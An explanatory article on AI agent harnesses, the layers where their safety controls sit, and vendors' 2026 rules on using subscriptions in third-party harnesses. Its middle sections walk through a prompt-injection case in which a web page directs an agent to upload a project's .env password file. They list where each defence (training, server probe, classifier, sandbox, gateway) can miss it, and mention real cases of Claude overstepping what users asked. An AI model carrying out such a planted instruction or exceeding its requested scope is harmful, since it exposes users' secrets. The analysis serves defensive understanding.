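# Should users and third parties be able to replace the harness around AI agents?

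## What a harness does and where the safety controls sit

An AI agent is a language model that can act on a computer as well as write text. When asked to fix a failing test, it opens files, runs programs, reads web pages and edits code until it succeeds or stops. The model itself only takes in and produces text, so separate software, called the harness, turns some of that text into commands, runs them and passes the output back. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are both harnesses.

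Most people get the model and the harness from the same company, though a different harness can usually send requests to the same model. The companies that make models and the people who use them disagree about whether users should be free to switch harnesses. Much of the dispute concerns safety, because many of the checks that stop an agent from doing damage are in the harness.

The terminology is new. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven harnesses for *Harness Engineering* and defined an agent as a model plus a harness, with the harness being everything except the model. Anthropic's glossary makes the same distinction: "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." In *Code as Agent Harness*, Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026) count sandboxes, permission boundaries, tools and memory as part of the harness, and leave reasoning, perception and planning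 to the model.

Harnesses differ enormously in size. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research baseline from Princeton and Stanford, has about 100 lines of code, while Codex had about 1.1 million in July 2026. Barbaste and colleagues note that Mini-SWE-Agent's reported benchmark scores are in the same range as those of far larger systems, though the developers measured the scores themselves and used different models. Most of the extra code in the larger systems handles safety, the user interface and extensions. So almost anyone can write a working harness, and it may have hardly any safety checks.

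### One turn of the agent loop

A harness runs a loop that begins by assembling the context, which is all the text the model will work from: standing instructions, a list of available tools, the conversation so far and the user's request. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that in Codex, the software on the user's machine supplies the tools and most of the instructions, while OpenAI's server decides the order in which they reach the model and adds its own system message.

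The model, running on the vendor's servers, then produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run the tests". Nothing has happened on the user's machine yet. The harness checks the call against its permission rules, which allow some calls, refuse others and hold the rest until a person approves. If the call passes, the harness runs it, adds the output to the context and sends everything back to the model. If the call is rejected, the model receives a rejection message instead and, according to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

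In Anthropic's example, the loop takes four turns, where a turn is one round trip. In the first, the model asks to run the tests, and three fail. In the second, it reads two files. In the third, it edits one of them and reruns the tests, which pass. In the fourth, it writes a sentence to the user and requests no more tools, which ends the loop.

Codex sends the full history with every request because OpenAI chose to keep each request independent of the last. Whoever controls the harness therefore controls nearly everything the model reads and everything it can do. Users can also replace either the harness or the model while keeping the other. They can point Codex at any server that offers the same programming interface, or point another harness at OpenAI's models.

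### Five places to put a safety control

The deepest safety controls sit in the model's training. A vendor can train a model to ignore instructions that come from a web page or file rather than from the user. Planting such instructions is called prompt injection, and it is the standard attack on agents. Only the vendor can change the training of a closed model, but if the vendor publishes the model's weights, anyone with enough hardware can retrain it. This defence has improved a good deal. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, attackers failed in all 129 browser scenarios that Anthropic tried on Claude Opus 5. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, they succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% with the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic ran the browser scenarios in its own software, though, so the result doesn't show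 how much of the protection comes from the model. Anthropic's *Prompt injection defenses* is more useful to anyone who plans to keep the model but drop the software around it, because it compares the company's browser agent as a bare model, with old safeguards and with improved ones.

Requests to a closed model also pass through servers that the vendor or its cloud partner runs, and the vendor can place checks there that users cannot switch off. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that share one underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations with approved work in those fields can apply for Mythos, but users cannot get access to it by changing Fable's harness.

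Some server-side checks may not cover every harness. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a probe on the company's servers that scans web pages and other tool results for signs of prompt injection and adds a warning before the model reads them. Anthropic presents the probe as part of a Claude Code feature, so users of other harnesses can't assume it protects them.

The harness itself also has safety controls. Claude Code has rules that allow or deny particular commands, hooks (small programs, often the user's own, that can block a tool call before it runs) and prompts that ask a person to approve an action. Anthropic reports that people approve 93% of those prompts, which suggests that many have stopped reading them. In auto mode, a second model, called a classifier, reviews risky actions and decides whether to allow them. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists auto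 mode as the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions in current versions.

Other developers have made very different choices. Barbaste and colleagues found that OpenCode, an independent harness, allows almost everything inside the project folder by default but asks before reading a `.env` file, where programmers keep passwords and keys. Pi, another independent harness, runs its tools with the user's full permissions and no checks. The reason given in its documentation is that a partial sandbox "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary." The harness's developer writes these controls, the user adjusts them in settings, and an organisation can lock some settings on the machines it manages.

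A sandbox uses the operating system to confine a program to certain files and network addresses, whatever the program attempts. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, once the user turns on the sandbox in Claude Code, commands by default can write only inside the working folder, can read nearly the whole disk, and can connect only to approved internet domains. The sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start, but not Claude Code's built-in file tools. Bolin describes a similar gap in Codex, where external tools that the user connects must supply their own protection. Whoever administers the machine can close the gap by running the entire harness inside a container or an outer sandbox, as Anthropic's *Sandbox environments* recommends for users who want every tool behind one boundary.

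The last control point is the organisation's own gateway, a server between its employees' machines and the outside world. The term covers both model gateways, which sign employees in and forward their requests to an approved provider, and outbound proxies, which inspect everything else that leaves the machine and can decrypt, filter and log it. The organisation's administrators control both. Anthropic's *Authentication* explains how they can also list the providers that Claude Code may use, but Claude Code itself enforces that list, and another harness would not read it. A gateway's controls apply to every harness only if the organisation blocks all other network routes and issues no other credentials.

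### The password file

Suppose a developer asks an agent to follow a setup guide on the web. Someone has hidden an instruction in the page for AI agents to upload the project's `.env` file to an outside address "for validation". The harness fetches the page, and the hidden instruction enters the model's context with the rest of the text.

In Claude Code's auto mode, the server-side probe may detect the trick and attach a warning. With or without the warning, the model's training may lead it to ignore the line. If both fail and the model tries to read the file, it will succeed, because Anthropic puts file reads on a fixed list of actions that need no approval, and the defence then depends on stopping the upload.

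The classifier reviews the upload command when the model proposes it. It sees only the user's messages and the proposed actions, because Anthropic deliberately hides the web page and the model's own explanations so that neither can sway its decision. The user asked for help with a setup guide and never asked to send passwords to a stranger, which is enough reason to block the command. In a test on 1,000 synthetic attempts to smuggle data out, the classifier missed 5.7%. That figure overstates the danger in that a real injection must first get past the probe and the model's training, but it may also understate it because an attacker who studies the classifier could do better than a synthetic test set.

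If the harness does run the command, an active sandbox blocks the connection unless the destination is on the approved list. This check is strong, but Anthropic warns that approving a broad domain such as github.com can open a path for stolen data, because anyone can have an account there and the sandbox's built-in filter checks only the destination's name. An outbound proxy that decrypts traffic could still find the passwords in the upload. A model gateway alone probably would not help, since the upload goes directly from the developer's machine to the attacker without passing through the gateway.

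Now let the developer switch to another harness and keep the same model.

| Where the control sits | What could stop the upload | After the harness is replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Model's training | The model ignores the planted line | Remains, but works with new instructions and tools |
| Vendor's servers | A scan flags the page | Remains if it covers every request; a check tied to the vendor's harness may not |
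| Harness | A rule, a person or a classifier blocks the command | Disappears, and the new harness's checks take over |
| Operating system's sandbox | The system refuses the connection or hides the file | Disappears if the old harness started it; remains if it encloses the harness from outside |
| Organisation's gateway | The proxy refuses the destination or detects the passwords | Remains if the network offers no way around it |

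A developer working alone who switches to Pi without a container still has the protection of the model's training and whatever checks Anthropic runs on every request, but nothing on the developer's machine would stop the upload. OpenCode would at least prompt for approval before reading the file. Hermes, an independent harness from Nous Research, labels material from untrusted sources before the model reads it and blocks a short list of catastrophic commands even when the user has turned approvals off. Switching harnesses can therefore weaken or strengthen protection, and measuring the effect requires experiments that change the harness but keep the same model.

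### Four things that "replacing the harness" can mean

The mildest way to change a harness is to extend it. The user keeps the vendor's software and adds rules, hooks or tools through settings that the vendor supports. A company could write a hook that blocks any command mentioning `.env`, and the vendor's own checks would still run. Extensions can also loosen controls. Users often approve whole categories of commands for convenience, and Claude Code drops the broadest of those approvals, such as unrestricted shell access, when auto mode starts.

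Wrapping means running the vendor's harness, unmodified, from inside other software. Anthropic publishes a development kit for this that includes a copy of Claude Code. Barbaste and colleagues describe two larger cases. OpenHands can run Claude Code, Codex or Google's Gemini CLI as interchangeable parts, and Omnigent, from the data company Databricks, adds a common set of policies and a sandbox across many harnesses. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* requires companies that host Claude Code in their products to run the program exactly as published and keep all of its sign-in methods.

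Modifying goes further, since the user changes the vendor's code, chooses which of its checks to keep, and runs the altered version. In practice, this requires published source code and a licence that permits changes. Alibaba built Qwen Code from Google's open Gemini CLI, but Google then moved its consumer customers to a successor whose source it does not publish. Vendors can also open a closed harness. Barbaste and colleagues listed SpaceXAI's Grok Build as closed in July, but rickhigh reports in *OpenAI Gave Away the Loop. The Meter Stayed* that SpaceXAI has since put it under an open licence.

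Replacing the entire harness, as in the switch to Pi, removes all of the vendor's client-side controls (those that run on the user's machine). People who argue about "third-party harnesses" usually mean this, but a rule against it may also apply to someone who only wanted to add a hook or read the code.

Vendors have a serious argument for keeping control of the harness. They test it together with the model, and the protection they measure belongs to the combination. Anthropic found, for instance, that safety instructions in its chat product improved Opus 5's handling of harmful requests compared with the same model without them. A vendor that answers to customers and the public for the result can reasonably object when someone removes the harness it tested but keeps the vendor's name on the product. The argument for user control is that users bear the damage. The stolen passwords and deleted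 files are theirs, the harness runs on their machines with their permissions, and the vendor's checks have known gaps. Anthropic reports that its classifier missed 17% of a small set of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped what the user asked for. People who bear that risk should be able to inspect the software and put a stronger check in front of it.

### API keys and subscription credentials

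Disputes over replacing the harness are often about how the user pays. An API key is a developer's credential that generally works with any harness, and the vendor bills its owner by the number of tokens (word fragments) the model processes. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2. A subscription credential is the OAuth sign-in token that software receives when a customer with a flat-rate plan logs in. The customer pays a fixed monthly price for usage up to a limit, and vendors often restrict the credential to their own software.

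Agents make the gap between the two expensive because the harness resends the growing conversation on every turn. A 50-turn session that averages 60,000 input tokens per turn uses 3 million input tokens. That costs $24 at Fable's list price, excluding output and any discounts for repeated text. A developer who works like this every day has a strong reason to prefer a flat rate and to want to use it in their favorite harness.

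Anthropic reserves subscription sign-in for ordinary use of Claude Code and its other applications, and it directs developers who build products on Claude to use API keys. According to Anthropic, Claude Code can also sign in to a pay-as-you-go developer account with an OAuth token and no API key. The type of token therefore does not show which kind of account is being billed. A valid token also does not prove which program sent it. To verify that, a vendor would need client attestation, a technical proof that the software contacting its servers is an approved and unmodified version.

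## Anthropic's limits on using Claude subscriptions in other harnesses

During 2026, Anthropic repeatedly changed its rules on whether a subscription covers using Claude in other developers' harnesses. API keys worked with these harnesses all year, so the dispute was over who could get the subscription's flat rate.

### From the January block to the October credits

In January, Claude subscriptions stopped working in OpenCode, which had been signing in with subscribers' OAuth tokens and sending request headers that identified it as Claude Code. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, confirmed that the company had "tightened our safeguards against spoofing the Claude Code harness", VentureBeat reported. The new filters also banned some users' accounts by mistake, and Anthropic began restoring them. OpenCode's team launched a $200-a-month tier that reportedly reaches the models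 through an enterprise gateway. OpenCode's creator, Dax Raad, also announced that OpenAI's Codex subscribers would be able to use their plans in OpenCode.

In February, Anthropic changed its documentation to say that using a subscriber's OAuth token "in any other product, tool, or service" broke its terms. This alarmed people who had built tools on the Agent SDK, Anthropic's kit for running Claude Code from other software. *Anthropic's Confusing Claude Subscription Policy, Explained*, from Engineer's Codex, reports that Shihipar replied that personal use and local experiments were fine, and that anyone building a business on the SDK should use an API key. Anthropic called the new wording a clarification and promised not to cancel accounts. The sentence quoted above does not appear on Anthropic's current legal page for Claude Code.

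Anthropic then went further, emailing subscribers that from 4 April their plan limits would no longer cover "third-party harnesses including OpenClaw". The Hacker News user firloop posted the full email in *Tell HN*. OpenClaw is an open-source harness by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger that can run around the clock and takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. Subscribers could still sign in to it with their Claude account, but they would pay by the token for "extra usage", which Anthropic now calls usage credits. To soften the change, Anthropic offered a one-time credit worth a month's subscription, discounts of up to 30% on prepaid usage, and refunds for people who wanted to leave.

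It was then unclear whether Anthropic allowed OpenClaw's other way of reaching Claude, which was to start the user's installed copy of Claude Code and pass it instructions. Peter Steinberger wrote on Hacker News that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, had publicly allowed this. Steinberger said he had therefore changed OpenClaw's default settings to use fewer tokens. But Anthropic's filters kept blocking parts of OpenClaw's system prompt.

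On 13 May Anthropic announced a monthly credit for automated use, to begin on 15 June. According to the announcement, as reproduced by the Japanese technology site gihyo.jp (2026), the credit would cover the Agent SDK, the command `claude -p` (which lets a script run Claude Code unattended), Claude Code's GitHub integration, and "Third-party apps built on the Agent SDK". People who had lost OpenClaw in April would have regained some use of it. But the credit would also have replaced the plan's coverage of all this automated use, which Anthropic would have charged at API rates, so someone who ran `claude -p` every night on a subscription could have been much worse off.

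Anthropic paused the plan on the day it was due to start. In a note on *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan*, the company told subscribers that the Agent SDK, `claude -p` and third-party apps would still draw from their subscription limits.

In the latest change, on 7 October, Anthropic began giving some subscribers monthly credits for its API. Anthropic wrote on its support page that "Nothing changes for your plan", and that the credits pay for the Agent SDK and `claude -p` only when the user runs them with an API key. Some press reports wrongly described the change as the end of every restriction on outside tools. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Claude突然白送500刀* (2026), reported more accurately that subscribers can spend the credits in any third-party tool that accepts a Claude API key, but not in interactive Claude Code. A Max 20x subscriber can therefore use $200 of Claude a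 month in OpenCode or Pi at no extra charge. This is a concession, but it does not change the rule on subscription credentials.

The May and October credits look similar in amount, but the May credit would have replaced existing coverage, while the October credit adds to it.

| Plan | Monthly credit announced in May, then paused | Monthly credit since October |
|---|---|---|
| Pro | $20 | None |
| Max 5x | $100 | $100 |
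| Max 20x | $200 | $200 |
| Team, standard seat | $20 | $20 |
| Team, premium seat | $100 | $100 |
| Enterprise | Varied by type of seat | None |

Under the October terms, a team's seats share one pool of credits. Anthropic's *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans* caps the pool at $500. Unused credits expire at the end of each billing cycle.

### The rules now in force

A subscriber may sign in to an unmodified copy of Claude Code for ordinary individual work, including when another company hosts that copy. Anthropic says on its legal page that its advertised limits assume ordinary, individual use of "Claude Code and the Agent SDK", so ordinary use also includes a subscriber's own scripts.

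Anthropic restricts outside developers much more. They may not offer Claude login in their applications or send requests through their users' Free, Pro, Max or Ultra plans. They also may not collect or store subscribers' sign-in tokens, and sign-in must go through Anthropic's own pages. Companies that host Claude Code may not pay for their users' Claude usage or resell it, and each user needs their own credential and bill.

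Anthropic's *Log in to your Claude account* contains the main rule for wholly separate harnesses. An API key is the "preferred" way to connect third-party tools, including open-source projects. Anthropic may, at its discretion, let paying subscribers who have turned on usage credits sign in to certain tools with their plan, and it may then charge the usage to their credits instead of the plan. It prohibits tools that misrepresent their identity to its servers or try to get third-party traffic counted against subscription limits. The rule predates the May plan, since an April version of the page, *Logging in to your Claude account*, has almost the same text.

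| What the user runs | Signed in with a subscription | With an API key |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Claude Code | The plan covers it | Allowed, but the October credits exclude interactive sessions |
| The user's own scripts, through the Agent SDK or `claude -p` | The plan covers them | Allowed, and the October credits apply |
| Another developer's product built on the Agent SDK | The developer needs Anthropic's approval to offer Claude login | Allowed |
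| A separate harness, such as OpenCode or Pi | At Anthropic's discretion, usually charged to usage credits | Allowed, and the October credits apply |

Anthropic's pages are not entirely consistent. According to the June note, still on the support page, "third-party app usage" draws from subscription limits, but the login page forbids tools from trying to use those limits. The May announcement probably explains the difference, since the apps it covered were built on the Agent SDK. Those apps run Claude Code underneath, so Anthropic's own harness still sends the requests, whereas OpenCode and Pi replace Claude Code entirely. On this reading, Anthropic treats the two kinds of software differently, and other developers seem to understand it that way. Three weeks after the pause, Raheel Junaid's *Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (Invidious Musings, 2026) quoted a warning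 that Pi displays to anyone who signs in with a Claude subscription: usage in a third-party harness "is billed per token, not your Claude plan limits."

One weakness of this reading is that, in the October update, Anthropic named only the Agent SDK and `claude -p` as drawing on the plan and left out third-party apps.

The rule that product developers should use API keys also covers products built on the SDK, although the SDK's documentation allows an exception for developers whom Anthropic has "previously approved". A programmer can therefore write an agent with the SDK and run it on a personal plan, but without that approval cannot offer customers the same agent with a Claude login. Anthropic is less clear about software that doesn't handle the login and instead starts the copy of Claude Code that the user has already signed in to. OpenClaw now offers this option alongside API keys. OpenClaw's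 *Anthropic* states that such use currently draws on the subscription and warns that Anthropic could change this at any time.

Using an API key avoids most of these questions. An organisation can issue its key to its own staff, provided that it pays the bill and does not resell the access. But API customers still depend on Anthropic. The company's commercial terms forbid them from using its services to build a competing product, and VentureBeat reported that staff at the rival lab xAI lost access to Claude in the code editor Cursor in the same week as the OpenCode block. In June 2025, the company behind the coding tool Windsurf complained that Anthropic had cut off nearly all its direct capacity with less than a week's notice.

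### What the flat rate is worth

Outsiders' estimates of the subscription discount differ widely. 12 Grams of Carbon's *Anthropic Did Not Make a Mistake in Cutting Off Third-party Clients* puts it at about five to one, so that a $200 Max subscription buys at least $1,000 of use at API prices. Zed (2026), which makes a code editor that connects to many agents, estimated 15 to 30 to one. At Zed's ratio, the Max subscription covered $3,000 to $6,000 of automated use a month, which the May plan would have cut to $200. A Pro subscriber's use would have fallen from between $300 and $600 to $20. The developer and YouTuber Theo Browne told his followers that people using tools such as Zed would see their usage cut "by 25x", which is within Zed's range.

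These ratios compare the plan with Anthropic's list prices. Anthropic's cost of producing the tokens is not public, so the ratios are a better measure of what users stood to lose than of what Anthropic was losing.

The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) gave a larger figure, estimating that one OpenClaw instance running for a full day could consume $1,000 to $5,000 at API prices. At that rate, a $200 credit would last one to five hours. Even by Zed's generous estimate, such an agent would have used up a month of the $200 plan in six days at most, so this level of use can't have been typical for a subscriber.

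The number of sessions a credit covers also depends on prompt caching, in which the vendor stores text it has already processed and charges less when the harness sends it again. Suppose the earlier 50-turn session with 3 million input tokens begins with 11,000 tokens of context and adds 2,000 each turn. Only 109,000 of the 3 million tokens are then new. OpenClaw's documentation lists Anthropic's prices for Claude Opus 5.5 as $4 per million ordinary input tokens, $5 per million tokens stored in the cache and $0.20 per million read from it. Without caching, the session's input costs $12. With perfect caching, the new text costs about $0.55 and the repeated text about $0.58, for a total of about $1.12. The $20 Pro credit would cover one uncached session or about 17 cached ones, before counting the model's output.

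A harness loses most of that saving if it keeps changing the start of its context, because the stored text no longer matches. A badly written harness can therefore cost about ten times as much to serve as a well-written one doing the same job. The user pays for this waste on a metered account, but on a subscription Anthropic pays for it until the user reaches the plan's limits.

### Anthropic's reasons and the charge of lock-in

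In January, Shihipar explained the block mainly as a support problem. He argued that unauthorised harnesses introduce bugs and usage patterns that Anthropic cannot properly diagnose, and that users then blame the model for faults in someone else's software. Diagnosis is difficult partly because Anthropic doesn't get the telemetry, or data on usage and errors, that Claude Code sends back. This data also has commercial value. 12 Grams of Carbon, which defends the block, points out that records of which suggestions users accept or reject help Anthropic improve its product.

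By April, Anthropic had shifted its emphasis to capacity. "Our subscriptions weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools," Cherny said in Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed*. The email to subscribers cited an "outsized strain on our systems" and the need to prioritize people using Anthropic's core products. Cherny also blamed poor caching in outside tools and said supporting them was "really hard for us to do sustainably", according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* (2026).

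Steinberger saw a different motive. He wrote that Anthropic had first copied popular features into its closed harness, and "then they lock out open source." He had his own interest, having joined OpenAI in February, but people without that tie made similar complaints. David Heinemeier Hansson, who created the web framework Ruby on Rails, called the January block "very customer hostile". Junaid prefers OpenCode's interface and argues that Claude Code can get away with falling behind better harnesses because subscribers can't use their plan anywhere else. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Claude Code Users Will Need to Pay More for OpenClaw* reports that Cherny answered the April criticism by calling his team "big fans of open source" and saying he had just submitted code himself to improve prompt caching.

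In the comments under firloop's post, a user named goosejuice pointed out that every plan already has a five-hour limit and a weekly limit. Goosejuice argued that Anthropic can lower those limits if they are too generous, and that it shouldn't matter which program uses the tokens. Another user, jmalicki, replied that Anthropic sets the limits on the assumption that few people reach them, because people sleep and take weekends off. Jmalicki guessed that an ordinary subscriber uses about 15% of the maximum and an OpenClaw user six to eight times that.

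The reply convincingly explains why flat rates are hard to offer for agents, which can run all night. But it justifies limiting continuous use, not limiting whose software the customer runs. A third user, zozbot234, suggested counting round-the-clock activity more heavily against the plan, whether it came from a person or a program.

Anthropic's current rules aren't based on how much load a subscriber creates either. One subscriber can run `claude -p` all night on the plan, while another who types a few questions into OpenCode has to pay by the token. The May plan would have separated interactive from automated use, which seems closer to the cost argument, but it also depended on how the user accessed Claude Code. Zed explained that a person using Claude Code through the editor's agent panel would draw on the small new credit, but would keep the full subscription limits by running it in a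 terminal inside Zed.

Lydia Hallie, who works at Anthropic, defended the May plan by saying that the monthly price was the same and subscribers would not "pay extra". That was correct, but critics were complaining about how much less they would get for that price. Kun Chen, a former engineer at Meta and Microsoft, said the change had made him "increasingly bullish about OpenAI", which was courting Anthropic's customers that week. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* reported that OpenAI had offered new business customers two free months of Codex.

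Outsiders can't determine why Anthropic imposed the limits. It needs to ration computing capacity, and it is entitled to sell a discount that applies only to its own product. Whatever the motive, the limits put competing harnesses at a disadvantage. By any estimate of the discount, even a developer who writes a better harness has to persuade users to pay several times as much for the same model. The October credits reduce that disadvantage for light users on the Max and Team plans, but not for Pro subscribers.

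### What the subscription rule protects

Shihipar and Cherny gave support, cost and capacity as the reasons for restricting subscriptions. They did not argue that outside harnesses were dangerous. The restriction would not have removed such a danger, because anyone willing to pay more can use an API key to run Claude in Pi, with no sandbox and no approval prompts. The login page recommends API keys for third-party tools without setting any safety standard for those tools.

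The rule most directly protects Anthropic's pricing by stopping people from using a discounted plan for work that Anthropic wants to sell at the metered price. Charging usage credits achieves this without banning any harness.

The reliability argument is more mixed. Heavy automated use can slow the service for everyone, and a higher price discourages it. But a busy agent on an API key uses the same kind of hardware, so the price and the rate limits protect other customers. Requiring an API key doesn't solve the support problem either. When OpenCode fails, its user may blame Claude just as readily as they would on a subscription, and Anthropic gets no more telemetry.

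Abuse detection is a better argument for Anthropic's limits. A company that can't tell which program is sending its traffic will find it harder to notice stolen accounts or resold access. The ban on storing subscribers' tokens is sensible regardless of the pricing, because a developer who holds thousands of them is an obvious target for thieves. But Anthropic's methods for detecting disguised software have been crude. The January filters banned legitimate customers, and Steinberger called it "trivial" to get past the later ones by renaming a few things in the prompt. The price gap also gives harness developers a reason to disguise their software. Since April, Anthropic has allowed harnesses to identify themselves openly and charge the user's credits, which gives it a more accurate picture of its traffic than a ban alone would.

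Any safety benefit from these limits is indirect. The discount draws people to Claude Code, which has auto mode's classifier and an optional sandbox, and some of them would otherwise have chosen a harness with neither. This effect may matter a good deal, because most people take the cheaper option. But the subscription covers Claude Code even when the user has loosened the permission rules, and it excludes separate harnesses even when their sandboxes are strict. The higher price of using Claude in other harnesses can also push people away from Claude altogether. Axios reported that after the April change, some OpenClaw users began looking at models they could run on their own machines, where none of Anthropic's server-side checks apply.

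## Google's Antigravity terms and OpenAI's open Codex client

Google and OpenAI also sell flat-rate plans that include tokens worth far more than the plan's price, but they restrict other harnesses less than Anthropic does, or differently. Google's subscriptions include its coding agent, Antigravity. Google at first prohibited using it with anyone else's software, but now lets other programs call it if they don't modify it. OpenAI publishes the source code of its Codex client and lets subscribers use their ChatGPT plans in several competing harnesses.

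### The February suspensions

Section 6 of Antigravity's terms originally prohibited "using the Service in connection with products not provided by us", according to *Important Reminder*, a post on Google's developer forum. In February 2026, Google suspended people who had connected OpenClaw to their Antigravity sign-in. Some of them paid $250 a month for the Google AI Ultra plan, and PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that they received no warning email.

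Varun Mohan, who leads Antigravity, said a "massive increase in malicious usage" had slowed the service for everyone else. He said Google had blocked accounts whose activity mostly came from outside Antigravity, but acknowledged that some of the affected users hadn't known about the rule. VentureBeat noted that Google presented the suspensions as a matter of access and load, not security.

Google and its users disagreed about how much access the users had lost. Google said it had cut off only Antigravity. Several users said they had lost their entire Google accounts, and others said they had lost Gemini CLI, Google's older command-line agent. One user posted an email in which Google said it had disabled the account for a policy violation, but the email didn't mention OpenClaw, so it doesn't show whether using OpenClaw was the reason.

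On 27 February, Google said it would restore access for everyone it had restricted for using third-party tools. But it kept the rule and made it more explicit, listing Claude Code, OpenClaw and OpenCode as prohibited in its FAQ and telling people who wanted such tools to use an API key. A later version of Google's terms called it a breach to access the service with third-party software, and gave OpenClaw as the example. The same terms let users choose an Anthropic model inside Antigravity, so Google allowed them to change the model but not the harness.

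The wording worried developers whose programs only started Google's own software. One had written a bridge that runs the user's installed copy of `agy`, Antigravity's command-line program, and displays the conversation in a code editor. The developer asked in the forum thread *Clarification Request* whether this was allowed, and was told that it was, because the restriction targeted credential harvesting, reverse-engineering of unofficial interfaces and services that share access among many people. The bridge could start the unmodified program under the user's own login as long as it never extracted, stored or forwarded the sign-in token.

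In a second thread, *Is invoking the official Antigravity CLI*, a forum member also said that launching the official program was fine. The member thought Google was concerned about its subsidy, which made Antigravity 60% to 90% cheaper than Google's cloud prices. Another developer then asked for an official answer, because the terms could be read to prohibit even using another company's terminal. The only reply was that the terms were "pretty clear".

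### The terms of 1 December

Google rewrote section 6 shortly after a scare about account bans. On 28 November, a developer named Noah posted a screenshot showing that Google had disabled his whole account. Other developers assumed Antigravity was the cause, and one wrote that he was "terrified of using my gemini sub".

Google's automated fraud checks caused the lockout, not Antigravity use. As Copes (2026) recounts in *Google Antigravity and Gemini Neon*, Noah triggered the checks by activating a gifted trial on an account he hadn't used for some time. Noah said so after Google restored the account on 29 November, and both Mohan and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, confirmed it.

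The new section 6 has three prohibitions, lettered (a) to (c), which 新浪科技's *谷歌反重力正式解禁！Claude Code 放心用，但这 3 条红线千万别碰* (2026) explains in detail.

Under clause (a), only Google's Antigravity software may use the sign-in token, so a user may not copy the token into another tool, even for private use on a paid plan.

Under clause (b), another harness may give a task to an unmodified copy of Antigravity, which completes the task itself and returns the result. The other harness may not modify or bypass Antigravity, or run the agent loop itself and use Antigravity only to relay requests to the Gemini model.

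Clause (c) prohibits sharing an account, pooling several accounts or reselling their usage.

Users can therefore wrap Antigravity fairly freely. The command `agy -p` runs a single prompt unattended, and users can call it from Claude Code, Codex, a script or a scheduled job. Editors can connect to Antigravity through the Agent Client Protocol (ACP), a common language for editors and agents. Users can also extend it with plug-ins and external tools. But they can't use the plan's Gemini allowance in a wholly separate harness. That may change, since Logan Kilpatrick, who heads product for Google AI Studio, had said that Google would take a first step towards allowing it on 2 December.

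Google had trouble applying the new rules from the start. Less than two hours after the announcement, it suspended the Antigravity access of a developer called Vineland, who was using it through Oh My Pi, an open-source harness. Vineland said Oh My Pi connected through Google's official command-line tool. Rody Davis, who works in developer relations for Antigravity, told another suspended user that Oh My Pi was unsupported and broke the terms. More than nine hours later, he said that whether it broke the terms depended on how the user had connected it.

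新浪科技 compared Oh My Pi with T3 Code, a coding tool whose chief executive, Theo Browne, had celebrated the new terms. T3 Code runs Google's official ACP agent and changes only the interface. Oh My Pi changes much more, according to its source code. It exports the user's credentials to its own encrypted store and obtains new ones from Google. It also supplies its own system prompt and tools, and replaces Antigravity's subagents (helper agents that take on part of a task). A program can therefore start the vendor's official software and still replace much of the vendor's harness, possibly including its safety checks.

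The clauses are hard to apply even with access to the code. For the article, Gemini 4 Neon and Codex were asked which clause Oh My Pi was closest to breaking. Gemini chose (b), while Codex chose (a) and was unsure about (b). Davis later gave developers a more practical test: they should leave Antigravity's harness and program files alone, connect only through ACP or `agy -p`, avoid internal interfaces, and not pool accounts.

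### What a suspension affects

Google's previous terms put a user's "Antigravity and/or Gemini CLI accounts" at risk, according to Sharma (2026) in *Google makes an important promise after account ban controversy*. A user who violates the new terms can lose access to Antigravity, but this will have "no impact on your broader Google account". That is consistent with Vineland's case, in which the rest of the account kept working.

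The promise applies only to penalties for breaking Antigravity's rules. Google can still lock an entire account when its fraud checks wrongly flag it, so the new wording would not have helped Noah.

Google also promises an "appeal path" for restoring access, but the terms' statement on suspensions doesn't set a deadline for a decision or require Google to explain what it detected or refund the subscription while the user waits. Google said publicly on 30 November that it would warn users before disabling a service, but the statement on suspensions leaves that out too. These omissions matter because Google's appeals have worked badly before. In the forum thread *Account Suspended for Gemini CLI / Antigravity*, a user reported sending the appeal form several times without getting a response. After the February suspensions, many users got their access back without having to win an individual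 appeal, through what a forum reply in *Appeal for API access disabled / Lost access to gemini-cli/Antigravity* called a "system-wide automated unban".

### The Codex licence and ChatGPT plans

OpenAI publishes the Codex command-line client under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone read, change and redistribute the code, including in commercial products. One third-party example is *Agent IDE*, a development environment built on a modified copy of Codex.

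OpenAI's list of Codex components includes source code for the command-line client, the development kit, reusable skills and the base environment for its cloud service, but the editor extension and the web version are closed. Chen (2026) writes in *Unlocking the Codex harness* that all of these products run on the same harness, which other software can control through an interface called the App Server. InfoQ (2026) reported that the App Server's code is also in the public repository. A researcher can therefore learn a good deal about the closed products from the repository, but can't verify that they run exactly the same code.

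The licence does not include access to OpenAI's models, so someone who modifies Codex still needs a credential. An API key is the simplest choice, but OpenAI's help pages also describe two ways to use a ChatGPT subscription. *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan* states that every ChatGPT plan includes Codex, even the free one, and instructs users to sign in through a Codex client. *Sign in with ChatGPT* covers other companies' software. Some partner tools can request permission to use the allowance in a subscriber's plan, and the subscriber can limit how much of it those tools use. This permission does not let them read the subscriber's ChatGPT conversations.

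So far, that arrangement is open to "a limited set of partners", and other developers have to fill in a form to express interest. The first companies to offer the sign-in include GitLab, Notion and Vercel, but the page lists no independent coding harness.

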